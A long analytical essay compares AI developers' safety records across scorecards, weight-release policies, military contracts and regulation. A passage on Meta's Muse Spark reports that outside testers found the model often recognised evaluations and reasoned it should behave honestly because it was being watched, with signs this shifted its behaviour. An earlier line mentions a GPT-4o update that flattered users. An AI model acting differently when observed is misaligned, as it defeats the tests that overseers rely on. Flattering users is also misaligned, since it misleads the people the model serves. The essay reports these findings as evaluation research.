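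### Only the American companies

Holding the owner's country fixed leaves Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in that order. The other four companies are excluded because none has a safety label under any of the five labellings, so they cannot be used to compare labelled and unlabelled companies in the same country.

Anthropic and OpenAI rank first and second, so labelling those two gives the strongest possible result. The p-value is still 1/10, the lowest that any ranking could give, because there are only ten ways to choose two companies out of five. Labelling three companies has the same minimum, because there are also ten ways to choose three out of five. If the three are Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the p-value is 4/10.

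This test could not have reached 0.05 even if missions had an enormous effect, so its failure to do so is no evidence that missions don't work. With two labelled companies, a perfect result falls below 0.05 only if there are at least seven companies in total (1/21 = 0.048), and the index has only five American ones. Holding a second factor fixed, such as open weights, would leave even fewer.

### Chance is only one of the explanations

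Even a very small p-value would only make chance an unlikely explanation. Shuffling the labels mimics the random assignment in a trial, but founders chose their missions, so the test can't separate the effect of a mission from the effect of the founders' reasons for choosing it.

It is also unclear what chance means for these nine companies. Chance affects a poll because a different thousand voters might have answered differently, but the index covers most of the frontier developers, which were not drawn at random from a larger population. The p-value compares the real ranking with what would happen if the safety labels were assigned to these companies at random. It doesn't predict what the next safety-branded company will do.

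The test also treats the nine companies as independent cases, although some of them have people in common. If Anthropic and OpenAI are counted as one unit, their average score of 2.47 ranks first among eight units, and the p-value rises from 1/36 to 1/8, or 0.125. The unlabelled companies aren't all independent either. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are all subject to Chinese regulators, so they are not fully independent examples of how companies behave without a safety mission.

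### Leaving out one company at a time

The simplest useful check on a small sample is to leave out each company in turn and see how much the gap in average scores changes. The gap is a better measure for this than the p-value, which tends to rise whenever the sample shrinks.

Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47 points and the other seven companies average 0.93, a gap of 1.54. The gap stays between 1.35 and 1.73 whichever company is left out.

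The gap is much less stable when the labelled group includes xAI. It is 0.88 points with every company included, about 1.5 without xAI, and about 0.5 without Anthropic. Anyone who reports the 0.88 figure should probably report the other two as well.

Running the same check on the graders would also be useful. If one expert accounted for most of Anthropic's lead, the lead would mostly disappear without that expert's grades. The institute could run this check without publishing individual grades.

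### Learning from single episodes

A researcher can also study what a company did when its mission and its interests conflicted, using Bayes' rule to assess one event at a time. The researcher starts with the odds that the mission influences the company's decisions and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the event if the mission has this influence divided by its probability if it doesn't.

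In February 2026, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to allow any lawful use of its models. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company.

Suppose a researcher starts out undecided, with odds of 1 to 1, and thinks a company whose mission matters would refuse with a probability of 0.6, while one that only follows its commercial interests would refuse with a probability of 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the refusal raises the odds to 3 to 1, a 75 percent probability that the mission matters. A skeptic might reply that the refusal was also good publicity and helped with hiring, and put the second probability at 0.4. The ratio is then 1.5, which raises the probability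 to only 60 percent.

Episodes that point the other way have to count too. Anthropic has given up its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fall behind. If a company whose mission matters is half as likely to do this as one whose mission doesn't, the first researcher's odds that the mission matters drop from 3:1 to 1.5:1, and the probability drops from 75 to 60 percent.

All of these probabilities are invented, but writing them down at least shows where two people disagree. Here, they disagree about how a purely commercial company would have treated the Pentagon. The method goes wrong if a researcher picks only the episodes that suit one side, or counts the same event twice under different names. It is safer to choose a type of episode in advance, such as large contract disputes, and include every case.

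### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists use process tracing to study single cases by following the steps between a supposed cause and its effect. For a safety mission, the steps might run from the founders' beliefs to whom they hired, then to who had a say over a release, and finally to a decision that the company would otherwise have made differently. Some pieces of evidence along the way are stronger than others.

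A hoop test checks for something that should exist if an explanation is true. Failing the test seriously weakens the explanation, but passing only leaves it possible. For instance, if Musk's fears about AI shaped xAI's practice, xAI should have people working seriously on safety. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, so xAI seems to fail this test, although it didn't answer the survey and might have a team that it hasn't described. Anthropic passes easily, but that is weak evidence that its mission shaped its practice, because a company that hired safety researchers only to satisfy regulators might pass too.

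A smoking gun is evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false. For example, board minutes would be strong evidence that the mission changed a decision if they showed directors delaying a profitable model, with no legal or commercial reason, and citing the company's founding purpose. Failing to find such minutes would be only weak evidence against this, because companies rarely publish them.

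Both tests are special cases of Bayes' rule. The table again uses invented numbers and starts from a 50 percent probability that the mission matters.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the mission matters | Chance if it doesn't | Probability after finding it | Probability after not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.02 | 91% | 45% |

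The published index is better suited to hoop tests, which can rule out an explanation, than to smoking-gun tests, which can confirm one. It records whether a company has a safety team, a framework or a whistleblowing policy, but it rarely shows why the company adopted them. A researcher needs internal documents, court testimony or former employees who witnessed the decisions to learn the reasons.

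## Where safety-branded developers lead and where they do not

On the AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI average well over a point more than the other seven developers. Whether they are more careful about everything or far ahead in only a few areas is a clue to the cause. Founders who fear a catastrophe have a reason to set up oversight bodies and fund safety research, but no special reason to delete customers' chats sooner. A wealthy American company with a large policy department might do well on almost anything a grader can look up, whatever its founding mission.

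### The lead in each domain

The Future of Life Institute's panel gave these grades in Summer 2026:

| Developer | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
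| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

When the letter grades are converted to numbers, Anthropic and OpenAI lead the other seven in every domain. The gap is about 2.0 points in governance, 1.8 in information sharing, 1.7 in risk assessment, 1.6 in safety frameworks, 1.4 in current harms and 1.2 in existential safety. These figures are approximate because letter grades don't show the decimals in the underlying scores.

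Much of the gap comes from how little the bottom five companies do, though. Google DeepMind, whose safety label is disputed, ties with OpenAI in three domains and trails it by a third of a letter grade in the other three. Anthropic has a larger lead over Google DeepMind, at 1.3 points in governance and about 0.7 in both current harms and safety frameworks. In risk assessment, all three have a C+, and OpenAI is narrowly first.

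Existential safety has the smallest gap because every company does badly there. The panel found no explicit safety strategy at any of the top three but gave them slightly better grades for their research and support of outside researchers. That is some evidence that safety-branded developers do more safety research, but Google DeepMind got the better grades too.

Anthropic led in governance before the events of 2026. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave it an A- in that domain and OpenAI a C-, a gap of 2.0 points that has since halved. OpenAI was then slightly ahead in current harms, with a B to Anthropic's B-, but by December 2025 OpenAI had fallen to a C-, according to the institute's Winter edition. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the current harms domain only in 2026, so those additions can't explain the fall.

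### Governance on paper

A safety framework should explain who decides what, so it is a useful source on governance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

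| Developer | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis | Risk identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |

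Risk treatment means safeguards and monitoring. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, so G42's third place is somewhat suspect.

Anthropic ranks first because of its governance score. Without that column, OpenAI would lead with an average of 33 percent, and Anthropic would be second with 29. Meta and Google DeepMind would tie at 23, and G42 would drop to fifth with 20.

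Anthropic earned much of its governance score by having a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who approves decisions to train or release models. No other company described such a post in detail. Anthropic's staff can report violations of the framework anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. It also sends its safety reports to the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as the board. One might expect these arrangements from founders who had left another company because they distrusted its leaders on safety.

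OpenAI's framework was better in some respects. It scored 90 percent on board oversight, against 25 for Anthropic, because its board can reverse a release decision and has a committee to review such decisions. Companies without a safety brand also wrote some of the best individual provisions. Amazon had the most detailed security measures (74 percent, against 40 for both Anthropic and OpenAI), and the AI chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest for building attention to risk into daily work.

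Google DeepMind's score of 12 percent may make it look weaker than it is. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and Google DeepMind says its own complements other Google policies, which they did not score. But the Future of Life Institute's panel had a wider range of evidence and still could not tell which body, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

The scores are also out of date, because the researchers rated Anthropic's May 2025 framework rather than the February 2026 version, which has a weaker pause commitment. The index's panel still gave the newer version the best grade of the nine.

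### Promises and disclosure

Sixteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as outside testing and watermarks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from these commitments, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83.3 percent, Anthropic 80.0, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3, and Amazon and Meta 66.7 each. The average across all sixteen companies was 53 percent.

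If all the indicators count equally, each is worth 3.3 points. In that case, OpenAI was one indicator ahead of Anthropic, which was one ahead of Google, and a different reading of a single document could have changed the order. The top six were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. Inflection AI signed in the first round but didn't make the top six. It had lost most of its staff by the end of 2024, so its score may be weak evidence about its mission.

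The lead can disappear when the indicators concern training data, computing power and how people use the models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 such indicators, and IBM came first with 95. According to AIgazine, Anthropic got 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic and OpenAI average 40.5 points, compared with 40.7 for the other 11 companies.

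Only eight of the 13 companies are also in the AI Safety Index. Among those eight, Anthropic and OpenAI average 40.5, and the other six average 27. This is the fairer comparison for a question about frontier developers. In the full sample, that lead disappears because IBM and the two runners-up disclose far more than Anthropic or OpenAI. All three sell mainly to other businesses, which presumably demand documentation, so an ordinary commercial motive seems to be enough to produce extensive disclosure.

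Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish nothing about the energy or water they use to build their models. Anthropic does better in the AI Safety Index's information-sharing domain because that domain rewards other kinds of disclosure. It is the only one of the nine developers that publishes both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a specification of how the models should behave.

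Anthropic also became less cooperative. It prepared its own report for the transparency index in 2024 but not in 2025, when the researchers had to compile one (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, so Anthropic's score of 46 might have been somewhat higher if it had prepared one, but not doing so is itself a lapse in disclosure.

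Evidence on privacy is scarce and doesn't establish a lead for safety-branded developers. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic discloses enough on all but two of the indicators where OpenAI does. The exceptions are its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders who find flaws, and its policy on keeping and deleting users' data. The data policy indicator measures how well a company explains its policy, so it can't show that Anthropic handles data worse than OpenAI. The AI Safety Index has a user privacy indicator, but the panel gives a single grade for current harms that covers privacy and eight other indicators, so a good grade could hide a poor record on privacy.

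### How far the scorecards repeat one another

Four companies appear on all four scorecards:

| Developer | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | White House commitments | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80.0% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83.3% | 35 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 76.7% | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 66.7% | 31 |

Anthropic comes first on three of the four scorecards and second on the other, but the scorecards share a good deal of material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of four independent studies. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence. Wang and colleagues modeled their scoring on the transparency index, and two of them, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the index. All four scorecards depend heavily on what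 companies choose to publish, so a diligent communications team could raise a company's score on every one.

Averaging several scorecards cancels out only the errors they don't share. If the errors of n scorecards have a pairwise correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent scorecards. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.7, four scorecards are worth 4 / 3.1, or about 1.3, independent ones.

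Scorecards that disagree usually measure different things. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on safety frameworks but far lower in the AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind relied on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Other raters also count research and model documentation, where Google DeepMind is stronger.

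### Documents and conduct

A company can break a written commitment. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed to sharing its test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. A company can also do more than it tells the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly lead companies to disclose information privately, where outside graders cannot see it.

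Current harms is the index domain closest to conduct, because the panel considers safety test results and real incidents. Alibaba and Z.ai have no published safety framework, yet both got a C- in this domain, only a third of a letter grade below OpenAI. OpenAI leads them by 1.6 points in safety frameworks, so its advantage is much larger in documents than in results. Anthropic leads both companies by a full point even in current harms, so better documents can't fully explain its lead.

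Whistleblowing shows a similar difference between policy and practice. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy, as one would expect if a safety mission influenced developers' behavior. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that OpenAI had not treated whistleblowers consistently with its policy. They said the same of Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, and did not name Anthropic.

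Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic looks especially good on outside testing. OpenAI disclosed that external testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use, which is too late to catch a danger that arises during that use. One reviewer noted that Anthropic had no independent audit of its risk assessment. No company in the index ran a controlled trial of how much its flagship model could help someone do serious harm.

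### Military work

Military contracts test conduct more directly, because refusing one costs money. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all abandoned earlier bans on military use, according to the Future of Life Institute. A safety mission evidently didn't keep developers out of military work.

Anthropic was early to enter national security work. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company introduced models for national security customers in June 2025 and won a Defense Department contract in July, and Claude became the first frontier model cleared for the government's classified networks. Anthropic kept limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

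The Pentagon demanded their removal when the contract came up for renewal. After Anthropic refused, the president went further than the supply chain label and, on February 27, 2026, directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic sued, saying the restriction would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

Hours after the Pentagon acted, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left room for surveillance of Americans. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI's new owner, SpaceX.

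OpenAI, which several of the labelings also count as safety-branded, made a deal with the same customer in the same week. If a safety founding mission were enough to produce a refusal, OpenAI should have refused too, unless its contract actually protected the same things or its mission had weakened by then. The episode is therefore better evidence about Anthropic than about safety-branded developers as a group.

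According to an analysis from Fudan University, even Anthropic's refusal was branding. On this view, Anthropic chose its two limits well, because they cover the most controversial uses and let the company appear responsible while selling to the military. Axios reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, so Anthropic's net loss was smaller than the value of the lost contract. But its motive should be judged by what its managers expected when they refused. They could not count on a surge in downloads, and a company that cared only about revenue would have had to weigh the chance of one against losing the whole federal government as a customer.

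The limits are narrow. The Future of Life Institute's panel criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements," including a reported link between Claude and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed about 120 children. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that its use didn't violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. By that account, the limits allow Claude to contribute to a lethal strike as long as a person approves it.

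The reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. They could have done the same for xAI, which promised to deploy military AI "without ideological constraints," or for Mistral, which builds defense applications and disclaims responsibility for how customers use them. Max Tegmark, the institute's founder, told Axios that every AI company gives in to its incentives, and that Anthropic is perhaps the most striking case because it talked so much about safety. If the reviewers held Anthropic to a higher standard for that reason, its B- in current harms understates its lead.

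### Whether anyone could have predicted the pattern

These results fit the explanation that a safety mission improves governance, research and disclosure but does nothing for privacy, openness or commercial restraint. This is plausible, since the founders feared catastrophes more than data leaks. But anyone could sort the areas this way after seeing the scores, so the explanation would be more credible if someone had proposed it beforehand.

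Past editions of the index allow a rough check. In July 2025, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was largest in governance (2.0 points), existential safety (1.0) and information sharing (0.7). These domains match the tempting account exactly, since existential safety includes research.

By Summer 2026 the three largest leads were in governance (1.0), current harms (0.7) and information sharing (0.6), while the two companies had the same letter grade in existential safety. The prediction would have correctly identified two of these three domains. Choosing three of the six domains at random would identify at least two correctly half the time (10 of the 20 possible choices). The test was also easy, because the companies were the same and most of the indicators had hardly changed.

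The account is weakest on commercial restraint. It says the mission doesn't affect such restraint, but Anthropic showed commercial restraint when it refused the Pentagon. A defender could reply that the mission covers surveillance and autonomous weapons but not other military work. But the defender could say the same of whichever limits Anthropic happened to keep, so the mission wouldn't really predict them. Anthropic's founding charter doesn't settle which military work the mission rules out, because a promise to develop AI responsibly could justify refusing all of it or accepting most of it.

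A fair test would also need a rival prediction. If safety-branded developers mainly publish more, they should lead in information sharing and safety frameworks but not in current harms. On the Summer 2026 grades, OpenAI fits this prediction better than Anthropic, because OpenAI ties with Google DeepMind in current harms while Anthropic leads both. One company on each side is too little evidence to choose between the explanations, but a researcher could register both predictions before the next edition comes out.

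Openness is harder to use in such a test because a safety mission could make a company more open or less open. Founders who worry about misuse have a reason to publish their test results, but also a reason to keep their model weights secret, so a low openness score might be an effect of the mission.

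## Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral: the effect of open weights

Three of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index publish the weights of their best models: Z.ai (ranked fifth), DeepSeek (eighth) and Mistral (ninth). The top three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all keep theirs private. Three developers picked at random would rank this low in only 4 of 84 possible combinations, or about 5 percent. Private weights, rather than a safety mission, could therefore explain the ranking.

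The simplest test is to compare only developers whose flagship models are closed. Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47 points, and the other four (Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and xAI) average 1.21. The gap is 1.26 points, compared with 1.54 when the open developers are included, so holding weight policy fixed removes only about a fifth of it. Alibaba publishes many of its smaller models, and Meta has published a large one since the panel graded the company, but counting both as open still leaves a gap of 1.14.

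### What a developer gives up

A closed model runs on servers that the developer or its partners control, so every request passes through their systems. The developer can block a request, check the answer, keep a log and ban a user. The Future of Life Institute recounts how Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its programming tool, Claude Code, in September 2025. Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool to attack about thirty organizations, banned the accounts and notified those affected. A developer can also withdraw a closed model, as OpenAI did in 2025 with a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much.

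Neither response works on a downloaded copy, which runs on someone else's machine and keeps running after the developer deletes the original. The new owner can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests through training that adjusts their weights, and fine-tuning on examples of compliance can undo this. Many developers also put filters around a model, but these are separate programs that the new owner doesn't have to run. According to the institute, none of the three open developers has safeguards that resist this kind of tampering.

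In return, researchers can test an open model without asking permission and study its inner workings, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to an AI company. But the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor, evaluate and respond to misuse.

### Sorting the 37 indicators

Publishing weights makes it harder to do well on five of the index's 37 indicators, whatever else the developer does:

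- protecting safeguards from fine-tuning
- watermarking, because a user who runs the model can skip the step that marks its output
- handling major safety incidents, because the developer can't withdraw the model
- reporting serious incidents to governments, because the developer can't see most of them
- risk treatment, because the developer can't limit access or monitor use after release

Only the first is about weights by definition, and classing the other four with it is a judgment call. Watermarking, for instance, hardly counts against the Chinese developers, because the institute credits them with following a national labeling standard.

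Open weights could improve a developer's scores on two indicators. The user privacy indicator rewards letting people run a powerful model privately, and the indicator for supporting outside safety research counts access to models.

| Domain | Harder with open weights | Unaffected | Could improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Current harms | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety frameworks | 1 | 3 | 0 |
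| Existential safety | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Governance and accountability | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 30 | 2 |

The 30 unaffected indicators include testing before release, whistleblowing policy and most elements of a safety framework. They also include the four sets of outside benchmarks, because these test a model before anyone has tampered with it. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break regulations or company policies, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 had the highest score, 0.94, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 0.93. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.86, DeepSeek's V4 0.78 and Mistral's Large 3 0.40. Z.ai's score shows that an open developer can train a model to refuse as reliably as a closed one can, so openness does little to excuse Mistral's result.

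Mistral is therefore right that the index penalizes open models on a few indicators. If the experts weighted the indicators within each domain equally, the five indicators would make up 11.4 percent of the overall score (3/9 × 1/6 + 1/4 × 1/6 + 1/10 × 1/6). Raising all five from an F to an A would add 0.46 points (0.114 × 4). DeepSeek would then have 0.93 points and Mistral 0.79, still well below Meta's 1.32.

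DeepSeek scores 1.81 points below OpenAI and Mistral 1.95 below, so under this weighting other indicators account for at least three quarters of each gap, assuming the experts didn't let a dislike of open release affect their other grades.

### What DeepSeek and Mistral left undone

The institute found no published tests of whether DeepSeek's V4 or Mistral's Large 3 could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. It also found no outside testing before release, no bug bounty and no company safety framework at either developer. Neither has published a whistleblowing policy or answered the survey.

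They could do all of this and still publish their weights. Open developers arguably have more reason to test before release, because they can't fix a dangerous model afterwards.

DeepSeek's best-documented security failure was also unrelated to open weights. In 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access one of its databases, which held more than a million records, including users' chats. DeepSeek listed no security contact, so the researchers had to guess at email addresses and LinkedIn profiles to report the exposure.

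Open weights might still contribute to these gaps indirectly, because a company that gives away its best model probably earns less from it and may have less to spend on testing. Alibaba is evidence against this, since it keeps its best model closed and has a large cloud business, but the institute found no dangerous-capability tests, outside testing, bug bounty or safety framework there either. Alibaba scored 0.87, almost the same as Z.ai, another Chinese company, which publishes its flagship's weights and scored 0.88.

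xAI is an even clearer exception. It has published the weights of an old model, Grok 1, but keeps those of its current models private, and it still ranks seventh, two places below Z.ai. Because xAI ran Grok itself, it could have stopped the chatbot from making sexualized images as soon as the problem became public, but it didn't.

Stanford CRFM reports that the five open-weight developers in its transparency index outscored the eight closed ones overall and in every domain. Three of the five, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, were in the bottom half, so the lead must come from the other two. Open weights seem to help with transparency but don't guarantee it.

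### Meta closed its weights, then reopened them

Comparing Meta before and after it changed its policy on releasing model weights avoids some of the problems of comparing different companies, because its founders and home country stayed the same.

| Model | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Open |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer, a smaller model | August 2026 | Open |
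| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open |

Meta offered Muse Spark only through its website and app, plus a private preview for selected users (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made the model even more proprietary than those its rivals sell. Meta began to reverse course in August with Muse Glimmer, an open-source model with 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). It then announced the release of Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

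Meta now ranks fourth in the index, whose panel graded the company during the closed period. It ranked sixth in the previous edition, when Llama 4 was its latest family of models. This rise seems to support the view that closing weights raises the score.

But Meta's rise in rank overstates its improvement. Its score rose only from 1.10 to 1.32, and it would have moved up two places to fourth in the new edition even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below 1.10.

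The 0.22-point increase still needs an explanation, and closed weights are only one candidate. Several other things changed at Meta around the same time:

- It had new AI leadership and described Muse Spark as the first product of a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work.
- It published a new safety framework the day before the launch, with thresholds for loss of control as well as for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons.
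- It published a detailed safety report on the model.
- It had outside groups test the model, including Apollo Research and SecureBio, and they finished before broad use inside the company.
- It answered the institute's survey.

An open developer could have done all of these things. Closed weights should help most directly in the current harms domain, which includes the indicator on fine-tuning, but Meta got a D- there while Z.ai got a C-. Meta's record on child safety may be part of the reason. Closing the model also left the panel with less evidence. The institute had no results for Muse Spark on any of the four sets of outside benchmarks, probably because most outsiders couldn't get the access needed to run them.

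Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. The model often reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Meta followed up and found early signs that this awareness affected the model's behavior in a few alignment tests, none related to dangerous capabilities, and went ahead with the release. With open weights, other researchers could have investigated the problem themselves.

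The next edition of the index will be a better test of whether Meta's score rose because it closed its weights. If so, reopening them should lower the score, as long as Meta keeps up its testing and reporting. If the score holds steady, the new framework and tests were probably responsible for most of the increase.

### OpenAI's open models

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, it fine-tuned gpt-oss as a malicious user might, to make it as capable as possible at biology and hacking. OpenAI reported that even this version did worse than o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both areas.

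OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and someone with better training methods might later get more capability from the same weights. But the test shows that a developer can assess the main danger of open weights before release. Meta's framework similarly requires safeguards on an open model to withstand realistic attackers who train it further.

The index grades each company mainly on its flagship model, so releasing the weights of gpt-oss could hardly have hurt OpenAI's score. OpenAI kept its best models closed and stayed in second place in both editions that followed. DeepSeek and Mistral take a larger risk because they release the weights of their flagships, and they have published no comparable tests.

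Google, OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba all release the weights of some weaker models but keep their best ones closed, so sorting companies into open and closed would be misleading. Anthropic is the only one of the nine for which the institute lists no open model.

### Why a company might keep its weights

Closed weights account for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the gap that separates Anthropic and OpenAI from the other developers. That share is an effect of the safety mission only if the mission led the two companies to close their models, and they might have closed them anyway to sell access.

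Anthropic's policy of keeping its weights private fits both explanations. Founders who fear catastrophic misuse would hesitate to release something they can't take back, and a company that makes its money by selling access to Claude wouldn't want to give it away. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, is much weaker than models anyone can download today, so publishing it would add very little danger. Protecting trade secrets is a better explanation than fear of misuse for why Anthropic still keeps it private, but the company may simply find it easier to have one rule for every model.

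Meta's case shows that a company without a safety mission can close its weights, and can even have a safety reason to do so. In Meta's tests, Muse Spark without safeguards reached the "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", but some of them were filters outside the model. If Meta had released the weights, people could have run the model without those filters.

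Meta didn't give this reason in its launch announcement, or mention weights at all. The software engineer Osmani suggested on his blog that competition, safety and regulation were all pushing companies like Meta toward caution.

Meta's return to open weights is just as ambiguous. Meta said that it had given the new model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of its risk framework, according to Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026). Those steps would make sense if Meta had been waiting for better safeguards. But Meta also had a competitive reason to publish, and Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) presented the release as a competitive move.

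A mission can also lead a company to publish its weights. Mistral's founders promised open models from the start, so its open weights are plausibly an effect of its founding mission, though that was not a safety mission. OpenAI's founding charter also favored open-sourcing its technology.

Documents from the time of each decision would help to show whether a safety mission or commercial interest better explains it. If Anthropic's founders wrote in 2021, before the company had a product, that releasing weights was too dangerous, that would suggest the mission shaped the policy more than if it first appeared in a pitch to investors. OpenAI's records could show whether it closed its best models when it found a new danger or when it found paying customers. Meta's internal discussions in early 2026 could show whether the chemical and biological test results came before the decision to keep Muse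 Spark closed or only helped to justify it afterwards. xAI's discussions would show whether anyone there raised safety as a reason.

If a developer withholds a model it could profitably publish and says which test result changed its mind, that is fairly strong evidence that safety influenced the decision. DeepSeek and Mistral could provide such evidence by withholding the weights of a model that failed a safety test, but neither has published any tests of dangerous capabilities for its current flagship model.

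## Mistral, the Chinese developers and the American states: the effect of law

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three developers whose best models were open when the AI Safety Index graded them, are all from outside the United States. Their low scores could therefore reflect their home countries and the laws there. If law explains safety practices, companies under the same laws should have similar practices, and those practices should change when the laws change.

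### What each regime requires

| Regime | Who must comply | Main safety duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for the most advanced models | Assess and reduce large-scale risks; notify the European Commission of the most advanced models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
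| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California, but with 72 hours to report incidents | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of AI services in China | File algorithms with the state; pass a security assessment before launch; label AI-generated content | In stages since 2023 |

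Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Signatories must always consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed, while Meta refused, according to ActuIA's *New Milestone for the AI Act*. Meta must still obey the Act.

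For the first year, the European Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. It can now impose fines of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also order a company to withdraw a model. The Commission's AI Office still prefers to start with private talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply.

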